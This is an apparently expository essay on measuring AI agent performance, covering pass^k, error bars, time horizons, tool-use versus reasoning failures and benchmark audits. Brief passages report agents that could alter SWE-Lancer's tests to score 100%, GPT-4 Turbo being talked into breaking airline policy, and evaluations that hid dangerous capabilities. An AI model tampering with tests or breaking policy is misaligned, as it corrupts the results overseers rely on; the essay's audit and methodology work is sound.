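The evaluator calculates pass@k or pass^k for each task, then takes the mean across tasks to get a result for the whole benchmark. The order matters. Suppose two agents attempt four tasks eight times each. Agent A completes six of eight runs on every task, while Agent B completes all its runs on three tasks and none on the fourth. Both have a completion rate of 75%.

| | Completion rate | pass@2 | pass^2 |
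|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.75 | 0.964 | 0.536 |
| Agent B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Agent B is more predictable, and its user can learn not to give it the fourth task. An evaluator who pooled all 32 runs before calculating pass^2 would get C(24, 2)/C(32, 2), or 0.556, for both agents and miss the difference.

When some tasks lose more runs than others, the completion rate depends on how the remaining runs are averaged. Suppose an agent completes all eight runs of an easy task. On a hard task, four runs are lost to crashes and the agent completes one of the other four. Pooling the scored runs gives 9/12, or 75%. Averaging the two tasks' rates gives 62.5%, because both tasks count equally. The second method is usually better for describing performance across tasks, although the hard task's rate is now based on only four runs.

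### ShellBench's three attempts

The same difference between tasks appears in ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday work for personal assistants. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, reports November 2026 results from 53,100 graded runs, covering 100 tasks, 12 models and five harnesses. A typical task gives the agent a short request and a workspace of almost 200 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of its runs, averaged across the harnesses. It completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% in all three.

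If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success, these last two figures would be about 95% and 24%. They are actually much closer together, so the agent must reliably complete many tasks and consistently fail many others. Results were mixed on 26.3% of the tasks. Koc warns that some of this variation may come from the grader, which judged each run only once.

The completion rate also depends heavily on ShellBench's strict grading, in which one missed criterion fails the attempt. In one task, the agent recommends a restaurant for a group dinner and must name the files that support its choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, which is all some users would need, but only 152 met every requirement. Of the rest, 331 failed only because they didn't name the necessary files.

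A December revision of *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra still has the highest average, 62.5%, but its score ranges from 55.4% in the Claude Code harness to 65.3% in Pi. If the judge cannot decide on a criterion and no other criterion fails, the run counts as not passing. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that their exported data do not distinguish retries from infrastructure errors, so readers cannot calculate the share of attempts that were scored or tell whether some harnesses lost more runs than others.

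### Error bars when runs share a task

A completion rate from a sample of tasks has a margin of error, which is easy to underestimate when each task is run several times. Desai and colleagues use the usual formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of runs. They run each agent five times on each of 20 tasks, so n is 100. For an agent that completes 30% of its runs, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points.

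This formula treats the 100 runs as independent, but the five runs of each task share its difficulty, its instructions and any defects in its grader. If an agent always completes six of the 20 tasks and never completes the other 14, the repeats add no information. The evaluator then has only 20 independent observations, and the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

Most agents fall between these extremes. With T tasks and m runs of each, the standard error is approximately

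SE = √( p(1 − p)/(T × m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. If ρ is 0, this is the usual formula. If ρ is 1, m cancels out and only the number of tasks matters.

ShellBench's published figures make it possible to estimate ρ for GPT-6 Astra. All three attempts succeeded in 48.8% of cases and none in 24.9%. For the average to be 62.5%, exactly two attempts must have succeeded in about 14.8% of cases and exactly one in 11.5%. Two attempts chosen at random from the same group of three therefore both succeed about 53.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% if they were independent. This gives

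ρ = (0.537 − 0.391) / (0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.6

If the same correlation applied to SWE-Marathon, the standard error for an agent at 30% would be about 8 points instead of 4.6. This is only a rough estimate because the two benchmarks are very different.

The evaluator can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ by finding the completion rate for each task, taking the standard deviation of those rates and dividing it by √T. This also explains why adding tasks usually narrows the margin more than adding runs. To compare two agents on the same tasks, the evaluator calculates the difference between their completion rates on each task and applies the same method to those differences, so tasks that are hard for both agents no longer widen the margin.

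All this assumes that the tasks represent a wider range of similar work. If the claim concerns only these 20 tasks, the variation between them doesn't matter, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the runs themselves, though it can still be large. Amar repeated the supply-chain games with identical prompts, settings and customer demand. In one game, from a scenario in which no calls had failed, the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in the first run and 134 times in the second. With three games per scenario, some of the pilot's conclusions about a model's response to a disruption did not hold when the games were repeated.

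### Accuracy and consistency since 2024

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, examined whether newer agents are becoming more consistent as well as more accurate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 GAIA questions and 26 τ-bench airline tasks, with five runs of each. For T tasks, they define outcome consistency as

C_out = (1/T) × Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where p̂ₜ is the share of successful runs on task t. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

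An earlier version of the study had a statistical error that scored any task without a unanimous result as 0. Four readers independently pointed this out, and the published version uses the corrected formula.

The researchers found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changes in the conditions, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Consistency improved little, while the match between confidence and average accuracy improved noticeably. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

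In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across agents, and outcome consistency doesn't follow it closely. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency, mostly because it consistently fails. An agent with 50.3% accuracy scores only 0.55, and the most accurate one scores 0.85.

C_out can fall when an agent improves, which is a weakness in using it to measure progress. If an agent goes from failing a task every time to completing it in two runs out of five, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Some of consistency's lag behind accuracy could therefore come from agents starting to complete tasks they used to fail. The true value of pass^k cannot fall when the chance of success rises on every task, and Princeton still reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for all the models.

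The study is also limited by its use of one harness for each benchmark. It sets the models' sampling randomness to zero where possible, which Rabanser and colleagues say may overestimate reliability, and its newest models predate the GPT-6 models in ShellBench. The broad finding seems credible, but the rate of improvement may have changed since the study.

### Time horizons

A completion rate depends on the tasks in the benchmark, and an evaluator can raise it by adding easy ones. A model's rate on one benchmark may also be a poor predictor of its rate on another in the same field. Chu and colleagues compared eight models' scores on *TerminalWorld* with their published scores on Terminal-Bench and found a correlation of only 0.20. Some of the mismatch may be because the published scores were obtained with different harnesses and settings.

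METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises completion in a way that depends less on the mix of tasks. It measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

To estimate it, researchers fit a curve to the results. A common choice is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

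where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the probability is 0.5. For illustration, let h be 12 hours and β be 1. The model would then complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon does not mean that the agent works for 12 hours, or that it can be trusted with every shorter task.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra, who works at METR, reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours), up from about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra explains that the test had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks were often guesses. The model also completed most of the available tasks, so there were few failures from which to estimate the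 task length at which its success rate falls below one half. The horizon would be even less certain for a newer model that completed almost every task.

Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

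The formula above assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, which may not hold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose almost as the formula assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons so that readers can see where the assumption fails.

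*TerminalWorld* offers a more direct comparison, because each task comes from a recording of a person doing it. The completion rate was 25% for tasks that needed at least 21 commands but took the person under a minute, and 51% for tasks that needed at most five commands but had recordings over three minutes long. Some of those long recordings probably consist of waiting for a program to finish, which is no harder for an agent than for a person. But most of the recordings were planned demonstrations, so they understate how long the developers would have needed to work out the commands.

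## Why tool-use failures are reported apart from reasoning failures

The main argument for counting tool-use failures separately from reasoning failures is that two agents can complete the same share of their runs and still need quite different fixes. Separate counts also make it easier to compare agents across harnesses, to predict how an agent will do with other tools, and to avoid mistaking poor tool use for a missing ability.

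### Two agents at 63.2%

Suppose agents A and B each have 200 planned runs. Infrastructure failures spoil ten runs for each agent, leaving 190 scored runs. Each agent completes 120 of these, or 63.2%, and fails 70. An evaluator reads the records of the failed runs and attributes 50 of Agent A's failures to tool use and 20 to reasoning, compared with 15 and 55 for Agent B.

A developer then gives both agents a better tool interface, with clearer descriptions and stricter checks on arguments, which fixes 80% of each agent's tool-use failures. If every fixed run succeeds, A completes 40 more runs and B completes 12 more.

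But the agent still has to get everything else right in a repaired run. In the refund task, an agent that can't retrieve the list of charges never has to decide which charge is the duplicate. Once the call works, it may decide wrongly. Let N be the number of scored runs, C the completed runs and T the tool-use failures. If the new interface repairs a share r of those failures, and the agent reasons correctly in a share s of the repaired runs, the new completion rate is

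(C + r × s × T) / N

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use failures | 50 | 15 |
| Reasoning failures | 20 | 55 |
| Completion rate now | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| With the new interface, s = 100% | 84.2% | 69.5% |
| With the new interface, s = 60% | 75.8% | 66.9% |

Tool use caused 71% of A's failures, and the interface repairs 80% of those. When s is 60%, this eliminates 34% of A's failures, rather than the 57% the developer might expect from multiplying these percentages. The evaluator would also count 36 reasoning failures, up from 20, although the agent reasons no worse than before, because the early tool-use failures had hidden later reasoning failures. An agent's shares of failure therefore do not predict how much it will gain from a repair.

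The evaluator can roughly estimate s from the runs without a tool-use failure. Agent A completed 120 of its 140 such runs (86%), and B completed 120 of 175 (69%). With those values, the new interface would bring the agents' completion rates to 81.2% and 67.5%. The estimate of s is probably too high, because tasks on which an agent fails at tool use may well be harder in other ways. To measure s, the developer has to rerun the tasks with the new interface.

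One objection to reporting tool-use and reasoning failures separately is that each can cause the other. A tool that returns far too much text can fill the model's context (the text it can take into account at once), and the agent may then lose track of its goal. An evaluator would probably call that a reasoning failure, although a better tool would have prevented it. If many of B's 55 reasoning failures were of this kind, the new interface would help B more than one would estimate from the table. Conversely, a bad plan may lead an agent to choose the wrong tool.

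This is a good reason to treat the counts as a description of where runs went wrong, and to test any claim about what a repair would achieve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, advising evaluators to compare how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, and to avoid causal claims unless they have run an experiment or something close to one. The counts are still useful for deciding which experiment to run first.

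### Different remedies

For Agent A, the developer should start with the tools. Fixing 80% of reasoning failures would raise Agent B's completion rate to as much as 86.3%, compared with 71.6% for Agent A. A developer who saw only that both agents scored 63.2% would have no reason to treat them differently.

Tool-use failures are often easy to fix, for example by renaming a confusing argument or returning a more helpful error message. Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, a coding agent whose designers substantially improved its SWE-bench performance by redesigning its interface to the computer, without changing the model. Reasoning failures may call for a stronger model, clearer instructions or more deliberation. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) cites two τ-bench leaderboard entries that differ only in whether GPT-5.2's reasoning mode is on. In the shop tasks, turning it on raised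 the completion rate by 14 percentage points and pass^4 by 23. Some of that gain could come from better tool calls, since a model that deliberates for longer may also check the arguments it passes to tools.

Tool faults and infrastructure failures need repairs outside the agent. Dreadnode's *Security Evaluation Operations*, a guide for users of the company's evaluation software, recommends that when most failures are infrastructure errors or timeouts, users fix the environment before blaming the prompt or the model.

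Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. This is their answer to "a win is a win", a version of the objection that users care only about completion, and that a customer owed a refund doesn't care why the agent didn't make it. They give the example of two coding agents that both fail a task, one through a small syntax error and the other by deleting an entire branch of the code. In their analysis of τ-bench's airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

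These examples show that a completion rate leaves out how much harm a failure does, which users care about but which is different from the failure's source. A wrong charge number could refund the wrong purchase or just produce an error message. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore give each failure two independent labels, one for the kind of mistake and one for its impact. Developers need to know the source of a failure to improve the agent, but the objection still partly applies to a buyer choosing between finished products. The buyer can't change either product, so the completion rate and the severity of the failures matter more than their source.

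### Fair comparison across harnesses

A model can do badly on a benchmark because the harness expects tool calls in a format that doesn't suit the model. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven benchmarks through one shared harness and compared the results with the published scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a set of database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. The run records suggest that most of the gain came from replacing a text format, which the original software often failed to parse, with structured tool calls. On τ-bench's shop tasks, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the original harness but trailed it by 28.7% to 55.7% in the shared one. Based on the run records, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format.

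These are old models, and newer ones have had much more training in calling tools, so formatting probably matters less than it did. The harness still matters, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven scores across ShellBench's harnesses show. If two models have similar numbers of reasoning failures in a harness, but one has many more tool-use failures, the evaluator has a reason to try that one in another harness before ranking the two. The counts alone can't correct the ranking, because runs that failed on tool use might have failed on reasoning later anyway.

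A shared harness doesn't remove the problem either, because it may suit one model better than another. Zhu and colleagues found that some scores rose and others fell. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 11 to 36 points on the three domains of τ²-bench. The researchers state the shared harness as a condition of the test and do not claim to have eliminated its effects.

The border between tool use and reasoning is a convention, and published schemes differ in how they classify a wrong argument in a tool call. An evaluator can still compare two agents by applying the same rule to both, and can check how much the comparison depends on that rule. If a stricter rule moved ten of Agent A's tool-use failures to reasoning, A's best possible result with the new interface would fall from 84.2% to 80.0%. If a looser rule moved ten of Agent B's reasoning failures to tool use, B's best possible result would rise from 69.5%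 to 73.7%. Even with both changes, Agent A would still gain more from the new interface.

When two papers use different rules for classifying failures, their shares of tool-use failures cannot be compared reliably. A difference between the shares may reflect the rules more than the agents.

### Results that carry over to other tools

A company that wants to use an agent will usually connect it to its own tools, which differ from those in the benchmark. The company learns little from failures caused by a badly documented argument in the benchmark's refund tool. It is more worrying if the agent can't work out which of two charges is the duplicate, because it will face the same decision whichever refund tool it uses.

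Kirgis and colleagues make a related point about web agents, which often get stuck on pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (tests meant to block bots). If an evaluator knows how many failures these caused, a company whose internal website has neither can expect better results than the overall score suggests. One whose agent must use the open web can expect these obstacles to keep limiting the agent even as models improve in other ways.

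The rule is unreliable in both directions. Some tool-use skills are general, such as reading an unfamiliar tool description carefully, so an agent that lacks them will probably struggle with the company's tools too. Reasoning failures depend on the benchmark's tasks, and the company's tasks may be easier. Kirgis and colleagues note that model providers now use more computing power to train models for particular proprietary harnesses, so a model that fails in an open-source harness may not fail in its maker's own. A useful report would therefore describe the most common tool-use failures as well as count them. Readers who know that one ambiguous date field caused forty failures can check other tools for the same problem, which they couldn't do from the count alone.

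### When poor tool handling hides an ability

The most serious risk is that an evaluator concludes that a model can't do something when it merely couldn't operate the tools. In a safety evaluation, this could lead people to release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed.

Some evaluations have produced scores that were too low for such reasons. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity evaluation in which researchers at Transluce raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reviewed the records of 6,390 test runs and found faults in tool use and refusals to attempt the task, neither of which shows that a model lacks the skill under test.

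METR (2024) published guidelines for measuring what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work on its training and tools, because someone who steals the model or uses it heavily may do that work. This process is called capability elicitation. METR tells evaluators to improve the agent on practice tasks, run it on a separate test set, and then sort the remaining failures into three kinds.

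| Kind of failure | METR's description | Examples that involve tools | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the fix works for nearly all tasks | Breaking a simple format; trying to use a tool that doesn't exist; ignoring a browsing tool and fetching pages from the command line | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | Struggling to use information from earlier in the run | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix it on the practice tasks |
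| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may harm others | Using one tool too often; a browser that misreads certain websites | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and count what remains |

Bugs in the tools, the task or the infrastructure always count as spurious.

METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them, so its categories don't match the division between tool use and reasoning. A malformed call is usually a spurious failure, while a poor choice between tools is often a tradeoff. Misreading a result could be a real failure if the agent can't keep track of a long record. Some spurious failures, such as refusing on ethical grounds or giving up with plenty of budget left, don't involve tools. An evaluator who reports 50 tool-use failures therefore can't tell readers to disregard all 50, but can look among them for spurious failures.

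The three treatments of a spurious failure can give different scores, for the reason Agents A and B illustrated. Counting the run as a success assumes that the agent would have done everything else correctly, as the 84.2% figure does. If the problem is fixed and the task rerun, the agent may still fail on reasoning, as in the 75.8% case. METR allows the run to be counted as a success, which makes sense when underestimating a model is the greater danger, but would be far too generous for a company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds.

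METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that evaluators will overestimate a model's abilities if they wrongly treat failures as spurious, and underestimate them if they overlook fixable failures. To guard against developers who would prefer a low score, METR regards it as evidence of gaming if the score falls considerably after an evaluator removes or repeats runs.

When METR published its recommendations in March 2024, it described them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether the three kinds of failure form natural groups. GPT-4 was the reference model then, and several of the examples reflect how models behaved at the time. The advice to look for a simple explanation before concluding that a model lacks an ability is less dated than the examples.

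### Errors per call and failures per run

The software can count error messages automatically, so it is tempting to use them as a measure of tool-use failure. The two are only loosely related. Suppose 5% of an agent's calls return an error, and errors occur independently. In a run of 20 calls, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Most runs with an error needn't fail, because the agent can read the message and correct the call. If e is the error rate per call, n is the number of calls and q is the chance that the agent recovers from an error, the share of runs with an error from which it doesn't recover is

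1 − (1 − e(1 − q))ⁿ

The table uses runs of 20 calls and ignores the extra calls that retries need.

| Errors per call | Chance of recovery | Runs with an error | Runs with an unrecovered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 64% | 64% |
| 5% | 50% | 64% | 40% |
| 5% | 90% | 64% | 10% |
| 10% | 95% | 88% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% | 33% | 18% |

An agent that makes errors in 10% of its calls but nearly always recovers fails about half as often as one that makes errors in 2% of its calls and recovers half the time. Judging the agents by errors per call would therefore favor the one that fails more often.

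Real errors tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands a date format will write every date wrong, so its errors fall in fewer runs than the formula predicts and are harder to recover from. Recovery also takes time and steps. Zhu and colleagues' tests allow 20 steps, so an agent that uses five on failed calls has 15 left for the task.

The type of error also matters. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the team that studied agent reliability, reports that agents often cope well with timeouts and malformed responses from a service, but the same agents could fail when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. A count of error messages also misses any wrong call that the service accepts.

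These differences affect how to read the claim by Kirgis and colleagues that tool-use errors account for more than 50% of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. If the claim means that the errors caused the failures, developers should work on tools first. If it means only that more than half of the failed runs contained an error, developers may learn very little from it, since 64% of all runs would contain one in the 5% example. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how often errors appear in failed and completed runs, which would help to settle this. If errors appear in 60% of failed runs and 58% of completed ones, they probably explain few of the failures. If they appear in 60% and 15%, they are worth investigating.

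### A model report

The illustrative report below gives results for Agents A and B, assuming 20 calls in every scored run. A call error is any call that returned an error message. An agent recovered if its run contained a call error but didn't fail because of one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 200 | 200 |
| Unscored runs (infrastructure failures) | 10 | 10 |
| Scored runs | 190 | 190 |
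| Completed runs | 120 | 120 |
| Completed / scored | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Completed / planned | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Tool-use failures | 50 | 15 |
| Reasoning failures | 20 | 55 |
| Failures caused by tool faults | 0 | 0 |
| Failures of undetermined cause | 0 | 0 |
| Call errors / calls | 190 / 3,800 (5%) | 76 / 3,800 (2%) |
| Runs with a call error | 122 | 63 |
| Runs in which the agent recovered | 82 | 54 |
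| Tool-use failures without a call error | 10 | 6 |
| Failed runs on which two labellers agreed | 61 of 70 | 63 of 70 |

The labelling rule belongs directly under the table. Here it could be to label the earliest unrecovered mistake, as Barke and colleagues do, and to classify it by what the agent wrote before the call, as suggested for the wrong charge number. The rule should also specify who settles disagreements between labellers. Real reports will seldom have zeros in the last two failure categories, and a large undetermined count is a useful warning.

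Agent A made more errors and also recovered in a smaller share of the affected runs, 67% against 86%. Its developer might gain as much by making error messages clearer as by reducing the number of errors.

The most practical objection to classifying failures is that it costs money. If two labellers each read all 140 failed runs, at 15 minutes per run, they need 70 hours in total. An evaluator with a fixed budget could spend that money on more tasks instead. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a small set of records closely is worth more than additional runs. That seems right for a developer looking for something to repair, but less so for someone who only wants a narrower margin of error on the completion rate.

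Software can help identify tool-use failures. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a scanner that searches tool outputs for "command not found" messages and lists the missing program each time. It needs no language model, so it costs almost nothing to run. A person still has to decide whether the evaluator forgot to install the program or the agent should have used another one. Language models can read whole records, but their labels also need checking. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that models were much less accurate when they had to diagnose failures without a list of categories.

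Labelling errors make agents look more alike than they are. If a labeller is right 80% of the time for both kinds of failure, Agent A's 50 tool-use failures would be counted as 44 on average (40 labelled correctly, plus four mislabelled reasoning failures). Agent B's 15 would be counted as 23, so the gap would shrink from 35 to 21. An evaluator who has checked a sample of labels by hand can estimate this effect and correct for it. With a tenth of the budget, it is probably better to label a random sample of failures carefully than to label all of them badly.

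### Official guidance

In January 2026, CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a draft known as NIST AI 800-2. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for defining an evaluation's objectives, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton's comment, the draft discusses common bugs in evaluations, recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. None of these provides a count of failures by source, but a reader could produce one from the transcripts.

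CAISI has also supported transcript review more directly, by contributing to a joint paper with UK AISI on how to build and check tools for it. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI describes this contribution and says it values transcript review as a way to detect measurement problems.

NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, leaves agent evaluations out of its scope. It says many of its practices apply to them anyway, and refers readers to the NIST draft, METR's protocol and the Princeton study for the additional problems. METR's guidelines come closest to the model report. They ask evaluators to read every test run that scored below the maximum and describe why the agent failed. They don't ask for totals by source of failure, which an evaluator could easily add once the descriptions exist.

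### What evaluation software records

Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software, already separates several rows of the model report. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples (one task each). One answer is correct, one is incorrect, one sample has a scoring error, and the grading model's verdict on the last is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the first two. Users can also set Inspect to score runs that stopped partway. With that setting, if the third sample had stopped with an error during the run and the grader had marked its partial result incorrect, accuracy would be one third.

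Inspect can also record a reason for each result. Its standard reasons distinguish failures of the tested model, such as a refusal or an invalid response format, from failures of the grader. They do not separate tool use from reasoning, so a wrong refund would be "incorrect" whether tool use or reasoning caused it. But the reason field accepts any text, so an evaluator could add the model report's categories.

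By default, Inspect averages repeated runs of a sample before it counts how many samples it scored. If one run succeeds and the other has no verdict, the sample's score is 1.0 and the count of unscored samples is zero. An evaluator who wants the number of unscored runs has to take it from the individual runs. Retries can also distort the results. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug in the agent affects only certain kinds of task, automatic retries give the agent extra chances on those tasks. It recommends checking whether retried samples have significantly different results from the rest.

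How an evaluation treats tool errors affects the counts most directly. Under the default in UK AISI's *Custom Tools*, the model receives expected errors, including command timeouts, refused permissions and overlong output, and can then try something else. Unexpected errors, such as a lost connection to the container, end the sample with an error. In an earlier version of the documentation, any exception in a tool ended the whole evaluation by default, unless the tool's author had chosen to report it to the model. The reasoning was that a malfunctioning tool "invalidates the assumptions of the eval".

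Authors can still override the current default. One of Inspect's examples turns a command's timeout into an error that ends the sample, so the run would normally go unscored. By default, the timeout would be a call error that the agent might recover from, and the run would count as a failure if it didn't. LatticeFlow AI's *Python Scorers* recommends leaving a sample unscored when the system under test doesn't respond in time, since such a timeout doesn't show whether its answer would have been right. Two evaluators could therefore run the same agent on the same tasks and report different numbers of unscored runs, call errors and failures. To prevent this, the labelling rule should also list which tool errors the harness passes to the agent and which ones end the run.

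## Audits of benchmarks: attempts that were scored wrongly

An audit examines a benchmark instead of an agent. Auditors look for mistakes in the tasks and graders, often by testing them with known correct solutions, known incorrect solutions and agents that do nothing. An audit should come before sorting failures by cause, because when a grader wrongly fails a run, the agent did not cause the failure.

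Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound benchmark. Under task validity, an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability that the task targets. Under outcome validity, a run passes if and only if the agent completed the task. Together they require that

has the ability ⇔ completes the task ⇔ receives a pass

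An agent's result on a task can misrepresent its ability, and a grader can also score that result wrongly. In the refund task, an agent without the ability being tested could succeed if the payment service allowed a refund on only one of the two charges, and an agent with the ability would fail if the service were down. A grader that didn't check the refund's amount would pass some wrong runs, and one that required exact wording in the notification would fail some right ones.

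### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on earlier reports of defects and on 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards. The checklist has 10 items on tasks, 13 on reporting, and others on grading that vary with the kind of grader. They applied it to ten benchmarks and found flawed grading in seven, flawed tasks in seven and incomplete reporting in all ten.

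A benchmark is among the seven if it fails even one item, so the counts are a poor guide to severity. MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering, counts as having "flawed tasks" only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python. The researchers ran experiments on several benchmarks to measure how much the defects matter.

| Benchmark | Defect | Effect on the score |
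|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Some tasks pass if the agent does nothing | A do-nothing agent scores 38% on airline tasks and 6% on retail tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can reach and alter the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Random test inputs miss important cases | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose answer matching and an unreliable AI judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
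| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The τ-bench result comes from tasks in which the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, and no particular message is required, so an agent that returns nothing passes. That agent scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Because it does the same thing every time, its pass^k is 38% for every k, while a real agent's pass^k usually falls as k grows.

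Zhu, Jin and colleagues say this overestimates performance by 38%. That figure is better understood as an upper limit, because a real agent may have passed some of these tasks properly, by looking up the ticket and explaining the rule. The defect also shows how the two conditions overlap. The paper's introduction calls it a failure of task validity, but the item-by-item scores list it under grading, and τ-bench is not among the seven benchmarks with flawed tasks.

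Three items on the checklist concern tools. A benchmark should specify tool versions, keep online services available within their rate limits, and detect interruptions and stop the evaluation. WebArena met the first item but not the other two, because a rate limit on one of its websites could lock agents out and the software didn't handle the resulting errors properly. GAIA failed all three. It has no standard harness, so each evaluator deals with interrupted services in their own way.

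These items matter for counting tool-use failures because, if a website blocks an agent and the grader records a failure, the trajectory will contain a failed call that a labeller could easily blame on the agent. Stopping the evaluation prevents this, but it is stricter than leaving the affected runs unscored, and it would defeat the purpose of a benchmark that tests how agents cope with unreliable tools. None of the checklist's reporting items covers the number of unscored runs or the number of failures from each source.

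### Repairs since the checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One of its checks accepted a trace of an attack without confirming that the attack had worked. The repairs removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points in agents' scores.

Several groups have repaired τ-bench. *SABER* (2025), a study of how agents go wrong when they change the environment, reports that annotation errors and underspecified tasks artificially limit scores, and introduces a corrected version called τ-Bench Verified. Researchers at Princeton University, who run a public ranking of agents called the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, removed tasks instead. The *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists known issues in 24 of the 50 tasks, and the leaderboard's main results use the remaining 26. Some of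 the removed tasks had the wrong passenger details in the answer key, and others referred to past dates that made the request impossible. In some, the expected actions broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy does not allow to be cancelled.

In March 2026, Barres and colleagues released τ³-bench, which has corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks, and marked the original τ-bench code as outdated. They say many of the corrections came from outside audits, including one by Amazon, and from changes that Anthropic and others proposed. An agent that does nothing may still pass some of the corrected tasks, since a proper refusal also leaves the database unchanged. Evaluators can easily check for this by running a do-nothing agent and publishing its score next to the others. The checklist includes such a baseline, but nine of the ten benchmarks didn't have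 one.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an audited version of WebArena from the software company ServiceNow. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes how practitioners retired one of the most widely reported coding benchmarks instead of repairing it. The paper's automated audit flagged the same problems as the practitioners without seeing their explanation. In another test, it found 14 of 21 issues that people had independently decided to fix, or 17 counting partial matches.

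Newer benchmarks have similar defects. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating graders, also audited official graders by running correct and incorrect solutions through them. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of the 82 audited tasks had graders that accepted an incorrect solution or rejected a correct one. One grader for a genetics task checked only for the genes that belonged in the answer, so listing extra ones did not lower an agent's score. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution after the auditors had removed one of its changes.

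### The Terminal-Bench audit

Buchanan and colleagues carried out one of the most detailed repairs, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Before release, these tasks had gone through human review, AI-assisted audits and attempts to cheat the graders. Users still filed more than 50 defect reports within months.

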